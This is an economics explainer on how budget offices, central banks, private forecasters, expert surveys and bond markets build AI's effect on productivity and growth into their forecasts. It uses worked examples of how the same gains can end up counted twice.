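CBO is likely to raise its forecast of productivity growth. Swagel said in October that the agency had detected an increase in TFP growth, and that its next forecasts, due in early 2027, would incorporate its views on AI and show stronger growth. He did not expect the extra growth to be enough to stabilise the debt.

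The coming revision creates a new risk of double counting within the forecast. CBO could raise its forecast of productivity growth because recent data are stronger, then raise it again because it expects more from AI. If AI caused part of the recent improvement, the two increases would overlap. CBO could avoid this by adding only the AI gains that recent data don't already reflect.

Outside estimates will also need adjusting again. If CBO raised its allowance for AI from 0.1 to 0.3 point, a study that found a gross contribution of 0.5 point would justify adding only 0.2 point to the new baseline, instead of the 0.4 point it justifies today.

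## How central banks and other forecasters treat AI

Central banks have less time than budget offices to decide how much growth to expect from AI. The Federal Reserve sets US interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year, and each decision depends partly on how fast the economy can grow without raising inflation. If AI has raised that limit, the Fed can allow faster growth, but if the Fed mistakes a temporary gain for a lasting one, it will set rates too low.

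### A mistake about potential output

The output gap is the percentage by which actual output exceeds potential output. A positive gap tends to raise inflation and a negative gap tends to lower it. Central banks can measure actual output, subject to revisions, but they have to estimate potential output.

A formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows how the estimate affects interest rates:

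policy rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

The neutral real rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. No major central bank follows the formula mechanically, but it gives a sense of the sizes involved.

Suppose the output gap starts at zero and output then grows by 2.5% a year for two years. The central bank has to decide whether potential output grew by 2.0% a year, as before, or by 2.5% because of AI. The table holds the neutral rate fixed.

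| Growth of potential, as the bank estimates it | True growth of potential | Estimated gap | True gap | Error in the policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.0% | +1.0% | +1.0% | none |
| 2.0% | 2.5% | +1.0% | none | 0.5 point too high |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | none | none | none |
| 2.5% | 2.0% | none | +1.0% | 0.5 point too low |

In the second row, the central bank slows an economy that was not overheating. In the last row, it credits AI with growth that came from strong demand, and inflation rises.

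If a budget office made the same half-point error, its GDP forecast would be about 1% off after two years, and it could correct the forecast the following year. A central bank's mistake is harder to undo, because interest rates affect spending and prices over the next year or two. Waiting for better data doesn't avoid the problem, because a bank that leaves rates unchanged while output grows by 2.5% is already acting on some estimate of potential growth, as Greenspan did in 1996.

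### The Fed's growth projections

Four times a year, each member of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, submits economic projections. These include a "longer run" growth rate, the pace the member expects once temporary influences have faded. The median was 2.0% in 2015, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Growth Rate* (2025), and 1.8% in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. It was still 1.8% at the end of 2025. In March 2026 it rose to 2.0%, although analysts had expected no change, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*. The June figures in the table come from Yardeni Research.

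| Median projection of GDP growth | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| March 2026 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| June 2026 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

By September the medians for the three years were 2.3%, 2.4% and 2.2%, according to the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报's *美联储FOMC经济预期*.

The medians don't show how much of the 0.2 percentage point increase in projected longer-run growth the Fed attributes to AI. The new figure only matches the one from 2015, when generative AI played no part in anyone's forecast. Longer-run growth also depends on the labour force. If FOMC members had cut their estimates of labour force growth by 0.2 point because of lower immigration, they must have raised their estimates of productivity growth by 0.4 point to reach 2.0% (CBO also cut its labour force estimate, though not necessarily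 by the same amount). They may also have been responding to two or three years of strong productivity data, whatever the cause.

The median also leaves out the new chair, Kevin Warsh, the committee's best-known optimist about AI. He did not submit projections in June, so they came from 18 of the 19 members, according to the FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026).

The June medians contain a faint sign that some members expect a temporary productivity gain. Growth in 2027 and 2028 exceeds the longer-run rate by a total of 0.5 point. By a common rule of thumb, growth that far above potential would lower unemployment by about a quarter of a point, yet the median unemployment rate falls by only 0.1 point, from 4.3% to 4.2%. These figures are more consistent if potential output grows slightly faster than 2.0% in those years and more slowly later, as it would with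 a level effect. But rounding alone could explain the difference, and the growth and unemployment medians may come from different members.

Economists at the San Francisco Fed have kept their estimate of trend growth at 2.0%. In the September commentary, Li described growth since 2023 as above trend and left open whether AI could keep it there. The estimate therefore doesn't simply extend the recent pickup in productivity, and most of any lasting gain from AI would add to the 2.0%.

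### AI as demand and AI as supply

The Fed's staff prepare a separate forecast for each meeting. In July 2026 they expected financial conditions and AI-related investment to help GDP grow slightly faster than potential in 2027, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Their central forecast explicitly included AI investment, but they gave no figure for AI's contribution. They treated the economic effects of adopting AI as one of the main uncertainties.

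Adding an outside estimate of data-centre spending to the staff forecast would count that spending twice. It might be legitimate to add a productivity gain, but the published summary does not show how much of one the staff had already included in potential output.

At the July meeting, several committee members thought AI investment would probably raise the growth of productivity and potential output in the coming years, but they were very unsure when and by how much. Members disagreed about how AI was affecting prices. Several saw its effects as limited to a few categories of goods, while several others thought it was already raising prices more broadly, or soon would, by adding to demand.

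In December 2025, a number of FOMC members thought that higher productivity growth, possibly because of AI, could lift economic growth "without generating price pressures", as quoted in TrendMacro's *FOMC Minutes* (2025). By June 2026, most members were warning that growth above potential, partly from AI investment, could prolong inflation, according to TrendMacro's *FOMC Minutes* (2026). Some still expected AI to lower costs eventually.

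In November, Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson said that the AI boom is raising demand and inflation now and might lower inflation later through productivity, as Schneider (2026) reported in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*. Jefferson did not estimate when. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, was similarly cautious that month in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum* (Daly, 2026). Daly showed a ten-year average of US productivity growth going back more than a century, in which electrification stands out as a long boom and the internet as a smaller but lasting one. AI enthusiasts had predicted something bigger than electrification, and Daly observed that "right now it doesn't look quite there." A ten-year average would barely show AI yet even if the enthusiasts were right, so the chart is better evidence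 of how long such booms take to appear than of the size of this one.

### Gains that people expect and gains that surprise them

Whether demand or supply moves first depends partly on what people expect. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, studied this with a multi-industry model of the economy in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024). In their model, AI raises output, consumption and investment in both the short and the long run. Inflation falls at first if people don't anticipate these gains, but rises immediately if they fully anticipate them.

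Suppose AI will make an economy 3% more productive in five years. If nobody expects this, firms find they can produce more while their customers are still spending based on their old incomes, so firms compete for sales and hold prices down. If everyone expects it, households spend some of their future income now, and firms build capacity for future customers. The extra output does not exist yet, so the additional spending pushes up prices.

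The same group's policy brief, *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* (2024), says the rise in demand also depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs. People who lose work to AI and can't find another job spend less, which would reduce inflation even if everyone else had anticipated the gains.

The United States in 2026 looks closer to the anticipated case. Technology companies are investing ahead of the revenue they hope for, and rising share prices have supported spending by wealthier households. But most people have probably not planned their spending around AI. The model's two cases are extremes, more useful for showing why the effect on inflation could change direction than for predicting how large it will be. The model's assumed productivity gain is also near the top of the range of task-based estimates.

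The paper's results are not a forecast by the BIS or the European Central Bank. The ECB's website has slides on the paper (2024) from a central bankers' conference at the Bank of Spain, but they include the usual disclaimer that the views belong to the authors. The OECD's and the IMF's estimates of AI's effect on productivity need the same care, because a research estimate from an institution's staff is not evidence that its regular growth forecast includes that amount. Subtracting one of the OECD's estimates from an OECD growth forecast, on the assumption that the forecast already includes it, could remove growth that the forecast never included.

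### Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates

Before becoming Fed chair, Warsh wrote that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). The argument is that an economy that can produce more has less inflation, so the central bank can set lower rates. Most of the economists in a *Financial Times* poll disagreed that AI would allow rate cuts, judging by the newspaper's summary in the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*.

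In InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals ‘American Ingenuity’*, David Doyle, head of economics at the financial group Macquarie, said Warsh's view assumes that AI will raise supply a great deal and demand only a little. Historically, higher productivity and profits have led to a surge in business investment, which raises the neutral rate.

The earlier example can include both effects. This version assumes that AI raises potential output growth from 2.0% to 2.5%, that actual output grows equally fast, and that inflation stays on target. It also assumes that the neutral rate rises by the same half percentage point, in line with CBO's assumption about interest rates. The table compares the policy rate with its level in an economy without AI.

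| Years of faster growth | Bank recognises the gain | Bank mistakes the gain for overheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 point | +0.25 point |
| 2 | +0.5 point | +0.5 point |
| 4 | +0.5 point | +1.0 point |

AI raises the appropriate interest rate by half a point throughout, compared with an economy without AI. But after four years, a central bank that recognises the gain from AI sets a lower rate than one that doesn't, so Warsh and the critics can both be right if they are making different comparisons. In the first year, both comparisons support a higher rate.

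The case for lower rates is stronger if the neutral rate rises by less than growth does or if displaced workers cut their spending, and weaker if borrowing for data centres makes credit more expensive for everyone. Fed staff who follow markets heard such borrowing given as one of the explanations for the rise in US government bond yields before the September meeting, according to that month's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026).

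Current inflation matters more than any of this. In September 2026 the Fed raised its rate to between 3.75% and 4%. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, described productivity growth as strong but inflation as too high, with core inflation (which excludes food and energy) at about 3.2%. The median FOMC projection for the policy rate in the longer run was 3.1% in June, which implies a neutral real rate of 1.1%. Using these numbers and an output gap of zero, Taylor's formula gives:

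1.1 + 3.2 + 0.5 × (3.2 − 2.0) = 4.9%

This would fall to 3.9%, the middle of the Fed's new range, only if the output gap were −2%. AI would need to have already raised potential output about 2% above actual output, which is about twice the gain that CBO allows for by 2036. AI alone cannot plausibly account for a gap that large, though someone could defend the Fed's rate on other grounds.

Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, said in a May speech quoted by Axios that it was risky to count on future productivity growth "to solve our inflation problem today". Warsh had already acknowledged at his Senate confirmation hearing that the Fed lacks the data to rely on AI easing inflation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Reserve Nominee Warsh Says AI Is Reshaping the Economy*. So far, officials have disagreed more in speeches about the future than over what they would do now.

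### Oxford Economics' adoption curve

Private forecasters are free to include a larger AI effect in their central forecasts. The consultancy Oxford Economics, for example, expects generative AI to make the US economy about 3.5% more productive over the next decade and 4.5% in the long run. Santaniello and Moroz (2026) explain the method in *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*. The forecasters first estimate the share of tasks in each industry that generative AI could perform or support. They then assume how quickly firms will adopt it for those tasks and, in the baseline, that it will mostly help workers rather than replace them.

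A gain of 3.5% over ten years averages about 0.34 percentage point a year, but Oxford Economics does not spread it evenly. It assumes that adoption follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up towards the end of this decade, then slowing as firms run out of new uses. In its forecast, adoption reaches 80% of possible applications by 2040 in most advanced economies.

AI's contribution to growth in a given year depends on how much adoption rises that year, not on how high it already is. Suppose that using AI for every suitable task would raise productivity by 5%. A rise in adoption from 30% to 38% in one year would add 0.4 point to that year's growth, while a rise from 76% to 78% in a later year would add only 0.1 point. The amount to subtract from an outside estimate therefore varies from year to year. Subtracting the ten-year average would remove too little in years when adoption rises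 fastest and too much when it rises slowest.

Santaniello and Moroz also describe three alternatives to the baseline and give world growth for the 2030s in each. The last column, calculated from their growth rates, shows how much larger or smaller the world economy would be after ten years.

| Scenario | What changes | World growth in the 2030s | World GDP after ten years, compared with baseline |
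|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Faster adoption | close to 3% | about 6% larger |
| Disruption | Fast adoption, but lasting unemployment | 2.8% | about 4% larger |
| Baseline | Adoption along the expected S-curve | 2.4% | |
| Disappointment | Slower adoption and smaller gains | about 2.2% | about 2% smaller |

The Breakthrough scenario adds about 0.6 point of growth to a baseline that already includes some effect from AI, as the baseline in Dynan and colleagues' scenarios does.

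The Disappointment scenario does not show what growth would be without AI, because firms still adopt the technology, only more slowly and less widely. The baseline could therefore include more than 0.2 point from AI. But some of the shortfall comes from companies cutting investment after poor returns, which reduces demand as well as productivity. The comparison between Disruption and Breakthrough is easier to interpret because productivity gains are similar in both, and displaced workers' weaker spending accounts for most of the difference in growth.

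Oxford Economics regards its baseline as cautious because the published estimates it considered range from a long-run gain of about 1% to more than 12%. Its allowance for AI is still about three and a half times CBO's over a decade. If a study found that AI made a gross contribution of 0.5 point a year to US productivity growth, that would therefore justify adding about 0.4 point to CBO's forecast but only about 0.16 point to Oxford's, assuming both have the no-AI trend right.

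### The AI content of an average forecast

News reports and government budgets often compare a forecast with the average of many private ones. Averaging reduces the influence of any one forecaster's errors, but it also combines forecasts that treat AI differently. The next table shows four hypothetical forecasters, the last of which extends recent growth and has no separate estimate for AI.

| How the forecaster treats AI | Growth without AI | AI included | Published forecast |
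|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 2.0% | none | 2.0% |
| Adds a small amount | 1.8% | 0.1 point | 1.9% |
| Uses an adoption curve | 1.7% | 0.4 point | 2.1% |
| Extends recent growth | unknown | unknown | 2.4% |
| Average | unknown | unknown | 2.1% |

Readers usually see only the last column. If AI contributed nothing to recent growth, the average forecast includes about 0.13 point from AI. If AI contributed 0.8 point of the last forecaster's growth, the average includes about 0.33 point. An outside estimate of 0.5 point would therefore justify adding anywhere from 0.17 to 0.37 point to the average, even if we accept the forecasters' views about the rest of the economy.

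Adding more forecasters would not narrow that range unless they also published their AI assumptions. Even one firm's practice can be hard to classify. Goldman Sachs, for example, includes AI spending in its near-term forecast, but readers cannot tell from that how much of its 2023 productivity estimate is in its longer-term forecasts.

Median forecasts, including the Fed's, also don't reliably show changes in how much growth forecasters expect from AI. An FOMC member whose growth forecast is already above the median could double the growth they expect from AI without changing the published figure. A member near the middle could change it with a small revision made for another reason, such as immigration.

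## What expert surveys and financial markets imply

To learn more about how much forecasters expect AI to add to growth, researchers can ask each of them how fast the economy would grow if AI progressed slowly and how fast if it progressed quickly. The prices of long-term government bonds are also evidence, because they depend partly on the growth investors expect.

### A survey of economists, AI experts and the public

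The most detailed survey of this kind is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts from five groups: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the US public and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the results combine the AI company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". Participants took about eight hours on average to complete the survey.

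Only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and just two of them came from the survey's list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for this, but the results changed little.

Respondents gave overall forecasts and then forecasts for three scenarios describing what AI can do by 2030. AI counts as able to do something only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios don't specify how widely businesses use AI.

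| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Their median forecast of GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of one-day freelance software jobs, unloads dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Does almost all five-day freelance software jobs, drives taxis anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Outperforms all freelance software engineers, cuts years of research to months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% |

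The groups differed little on the chance of rapid progress. Superforecasters put it at 12.6% and the public at 18.1%.

The next table gives each group's median forecasts of yearly growth, with the forecasts for rapid progress in brackets.

| Group | GDP, 2025–2029 | GDP, 2045–2049 | TFP, to 2030 | TFP, to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (3.3%) | 2.5% (3.5%) | 1.2% (2.0%) | 1.5% (2.5%) |
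| AI experts | 2.5% (3.7%) | 3.0% (5.3%) | 1.2% (1.9%) | 1.7% (2.5%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (3.7%) | 2.5% (4.0%) | 1.0% (2.0%) | 1.0% (2.2%) |
| Public | 2.4% (3.5%) | 2.8% (4.5%) | 1.0% (2.0%) | 1.3% (2.5%) |

Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects growth below the 1951–1973 average of 4.1%, and no group's median comes near the 20–30% that some growth models predict. But the economists are much less certain about growth in this rapid-progress scenario, with a median range of 1.0% to 7.0% for the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

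Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. Some expected an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration to offset part of AI's gains, so their forecasts include more growth from AI than the totals suggest.

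### Subtracting an official baseline

One way to estimate AI's effect from the survey is to subtract an official forecast from the economists' forecast. Karger and colleagues compare the economists' forecast of 2.5% growth for 2025–2029 with nine others. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's is 2.8%. Subtracting a typical baseline of 2.0% leaves 0.5 percentage point.

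The same subtraction gives 0.8 point for the long run, using the 1.7% that the paper's abstract describes as typical. But the two forecasts the paper compares for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%, which would make the difference 0.9 to 1.2 points.

These differences from the baseline combine disagreement about AI with disagreement about everything else, including the size of the labour force. CBO projects that about 62.1% of adults will be working or looking for work in the late 2040s, while the median economist expects 58.3% by 2050. The lower figure implies a labour force about 6% smaller, which would lower annual growth by roughly a quarter of a percentage point over 25 years. The economists still expect faster GDP growth than CBO does, so they must be more optimistic about productivity than the difference in GDP growth suggests.

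This disagreement over the labour force depends little on how fast AI improves. Even if AI progresses slowly, the economists expect a participation rate of only 59.2% in 2050.

Comparing forecasts of total factor productivity (TFP) growth removes the labour force from the calculation. The economists' forecast of 1.2% a year is about 0.4 point above CBO's average of 0.8% for 2025–2029, and their 1.5% for the later period exceeds CBO's forecast by about the same amount. This gap may not equal the effect the economists expect from AI, because they may disagree with CBO about other sources of TFP growth, and CBO's figures already include a small addition for AI. The gap is also smaller if the 1.2% is compared with recent TFP growth rather than CBO's forecast. TFP had been growing by just under 1.0% a year, only about 0.2 point less than the economists expect.

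### Comparing the same person's forecasts

The other way is to compare what the same people forecast in different scenarios. An economist who expects low immigration presumably expects it whether AI progresses slowly or quickly, so most of that view's effect cancels out. The median GDP forecast for 2025–2029 is 1.3 points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress.

Weighting the three forecasts by their probabilities gives almost exactly the economists' overall forecast:

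0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

Subtracting the 2.0% growth forecast for slow AI progress leaves 0.5 percentage points, the same as subtracting an official baseline, because economists who assume slow progress forecast about the same growth as official agencies do. This difference measures the benefit of AI progressing faster than in the slow scenario, not the total benefit of AI.

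AI in the slow scenario is already a capable assistant, so it presumably adds something to growth. If it adds 0.2 percentage points, the trend without AI is 1.8%, and the economists' forecast includes a total AI contribution of 0.7 points. Adding all 0.7 points to an official baseline of 2.0% would give 2.7%, more than the 2.5% the economists expect. The survey didn't ask for a forecast without AI, so AI's actual contribution in the slow scenario is unknown.

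As with the Fed's projections, the published medians may come from different people. The economists' median forecast of labour productivity growth to 2030 is 2.0% overall. Their medians for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are 2.0%, 2.5% and 3.2%, which average 2.4% when weighted by probability. The apparent effect of AI progress beyond the slow scenario is therefore zero using the overall median, or 0.4 point using the weighted average. It would be more reliable to calculate the difference between scenarios for each respondent and then take the median of those differences.

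The difference between scenarios also reflects factors other than AI. Karger and colleagues point out that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways from one with slow progress.

### Where the forecasters disagree

The survey also helps show whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about the economy. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts, including each person's own uncertainty, into one distribution and split its variance into four parts.

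| Source of variation in GDP growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

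On these figures, economists' disagreement over how a given level of AI would affect growth is about 50 times as large as their disagreement over how fast AI will improve. Cunningham's survey of published estimates had instead concluded that most of the disagreement is about AI progress.

The method exaggerates the contrast. Respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast, so Karger and colleagues had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario. Disagreement about which of those two is more likely therefore counts as disagreement about the economy. The economists differed considerably on this, with the middle half putting the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. A rough calculation using that spread and the 0.6-point difference in growth suggests moving about 2 of the 16.1 percentage points for 2025–2029 from the second row to the fourth.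 Disagreement about the economy would still be five or six times as large.

Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate. Some people in the AI industry expect progress well beyond the rapid scenario, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent this group.

### AI progress since the survey

AI has improved quickly since the survey began. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for AI to complete it in 50% of attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The length has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

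The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI on real paid freelance projects. At first, the best AI matched or beat a human professional on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

These results suggest that AI can already complete half of all one-day software jobs, which meets the slow scenario's standard about four years early. The moderate scenario requires AI to complete almost all five-day jobs, which take about 40 hours each. At the current pace, METR's measure would pass 40 hours in about two months, but it only requires AI to succeed half the time. If near-complete success on 40-hour jobs required a measure ten times as long, or 400 hours, AI would reach it in early 2028.

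Slow progress now looks much less likely than the 39% chance the economists gave it, at least for work done on a computer. The results provide no evidence about robots, which the scenarios also include, and METR's tasks are easier to check than the work in many real jobs.

The next table shows how much expected growth would rise if the scenarios' probabilities changed but the economists' growth forecast for each scenario stayed the same. The probabilities after the first row are hypothetical.

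| Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Expected GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 55% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.3% |

Even ruling out slow progress and giving rapid progress an even chance adds only about half a point. In February 2026, respondents to another survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts differed little, according to Karger and colleagues. News about AI capabilities therefore won't change these forecasts much unless economists also change their minds about how quickly businesses can use those capabilities.

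### Why rapid growth should raise interest rates

Investors also have reason to think about AI's effect on growth, because they lose money if they misjudge it. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to test what investors believe. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who think AI might kill everyone also have less reason to save, so either belief should raise rates.

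In simplified form:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth of consumption − an allowance for uncertainty

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, one more percentage point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by one point. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution.

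The test works best for extreme outcomes. Suppose γ is 1 and growth is normally 2%. A one-in-ten chance of 30% growth in a given year would raise that year's interest rate by about 2.2 points. A one-in-ten chance of 5% growth would raise it by only 0.3 point, which other influences on interest rates could easily hide.

In 2023 Chow and colleagues argued that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon, so either it was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. In a March 2026 interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin still thought that markets did not expect 30% growth soon, but he accepted that 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. The survey's forecasts all fall in the range where interest rates are a weak test.

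### Bond yields around AI model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines what happens to bond yields when investors learn something new about AI. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures.

Prices move only when news differs from what investors already expected. Suppose investors expect AI to add 1.0 point to growth and raise their forecast to 1.1 after a new model is released. On the theory above, yields rise only enough to reflect the extra 0.1. If the model is disappointing and they lower their forecast to 0.9, yields fall, even though investors still expect AI to add nearly a full point. The reaction to a release therefore measures a change in expectations and can't show how much AI growth investors had already included in bond prices.

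In their July 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi study 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

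To test whether the fall could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days before and after a release, the fall was larger than chance would normally produce, even after they corrected for testing many bonds. Over the 30 days before and after, it was not statistically significant after the same correction.

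They then divided the releases by whether the expected date for general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier and did not change significantly around the other 13. This makes it less likely that an unrelated event explains the result, but the simple theory predicts that yields should rise when general AI is expected sooner.

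### Competing explanations for the fall

The most direct reading is that each release made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. If γ is 2, the average fall corresponds to each release lowering expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that would total about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and discuss several other interpretations.

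AI might make the economy richer without making typical bond buyers richer. If the gains go mainly to shareholders, people who depend on wages may save more in safe bonds, which would lower yields. Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), is an extreme case, with growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If the model is right, low interest rates are weak evidence about whether investors expect transformative AI.

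Another explanation is that faster growth makes government bonds safer. Hanno Lustig, writing with Kung and Paron, argues in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth could lower yields by about 0.7 point. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.07 to 0.09 point, so each release would need to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 point. The same fall in yields can therefore mean that investors expect either faster or slower growth. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if this explanation were right.

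The effect of growth on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected to the original test on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to valuable new products, such as treatments that extend life, people might save more now to afford them later. Andrews and Farboodi list models in which faster growth need not raise interest rates, including ones with a growing variety of goods.

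Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep private but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. One possible reason is that investors expect the two kinds of AI to distribute gains differently, which would make yields a poor measure of total growth.

### What long-term rates show in 2026

Long-term interest rates have risen even though they fell around model releases. The real yield on 30-year inflation-protected bonds was 2.75% in late March, according to Halperin, and 3.02% on 20 August, according to Kotok (2026) in *The Scott Bessent Trade*. It was still about 2.95% in late September. Kotok says investors had not seen a 3% real yield for 25 years.

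Some of this may come from AI. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reported in October that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through higher growth expectations. They considered inflation and government deficits more important. In August, Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) linked high real yields across major economies to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Such borrowing can raise interest rates even without faster growth.

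Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, used bond prices to estimate that the neutral real rate has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. In the three-day periods around 26 AI releases up to September 2025, their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage point. News about taxes and government spending explained at most about 20% of the rise, and they call the remainder a puzzle.

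ING's estimate and this result may both be right, since they cover different periods. Investors can also change their view of AI on other days, such as when a company reports earnings or announces a larger data-centre budget. But Christensen and Rudebusch's result is a good reason not to assume that AI caused the rise just because both happened in the same years.

Under the simple theory, the size of the rise in the neutral rate limits how much extra growth investors can be expecting. If growth expectations explained the whole 1-point rise, investors would have raised their long-run growth forecast by 1 point if γ is 1, or by half a point if γ is 2. If AI explained only a fifth of the rise (ING's share, used here for illustration), the forecast increase would be 0.1 to 0.2 point, close to CBO's explicit addition for AI.

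A forecaster shouldn't add even that amount to an official baseline. Investors read official forecasts, so the baseline probably already includes some of the growth they expect.

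## Forecasts of very fast growth and the trend they start from

Some researchers think AI could raise growth to 10% or even 30% a year, far above the 3.5% that economists forecast for the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. At such rates it hardly matters how much AI an official forecast already includes. Past growth still helps us judge how likely these rates are, because it is the main evidence of how much automation can add to growth.

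### How large an effect makes the overlap unimportant

Suppose an official forecast of 2.0% growth already includes either 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points from AI and is correct about the rest of the economy.

| Gross AI contribution | Careless sum | Expected growth if the overlap is 0.1 point | Expected growth if the overlap is 0.5 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 point | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 2 points | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
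| 10 points | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| 30 points | 32.0% | 31.9% | 31.5% |

In the first row, the half-point overlap equals AI's whole contribution, so there is nothing to add to the forecast. The economy takes 35 years to double, compared with 28 years if the overlap is counted twice. With a 10-point contribution, counting the same half point twice shortens the doubling time only from 6.4 years to 6.1.

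In either case, the mistake makes estimated output after ten years about 5% too high. But with a 10-point contribution, the economy has roughly tripled by then, and other errors are larger. For example, if the gain started one year late, output after ten years would be about 9% lower.

Korinek and colleagues assume that GDP would grow 2% a year without AI. Cunningham's collection of quotations, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), includes a model in which full automation within 20 years raises growth roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year, which implies a starting trend of about 1.8%. The 18% is total growth, so it replaces an official forecast, and adding the two would count the trend twice.

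### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a world economy in which AI gradually takes over the tasks people do. Investment in chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Developers use some of it to train AI systems and some to run them. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and running the systems supplies "digital workers" to do them. These workers produce output alongside people, machines and land, and the economy invests part of that output in more compute.

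Each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks, once AI has passed a starting threshold:

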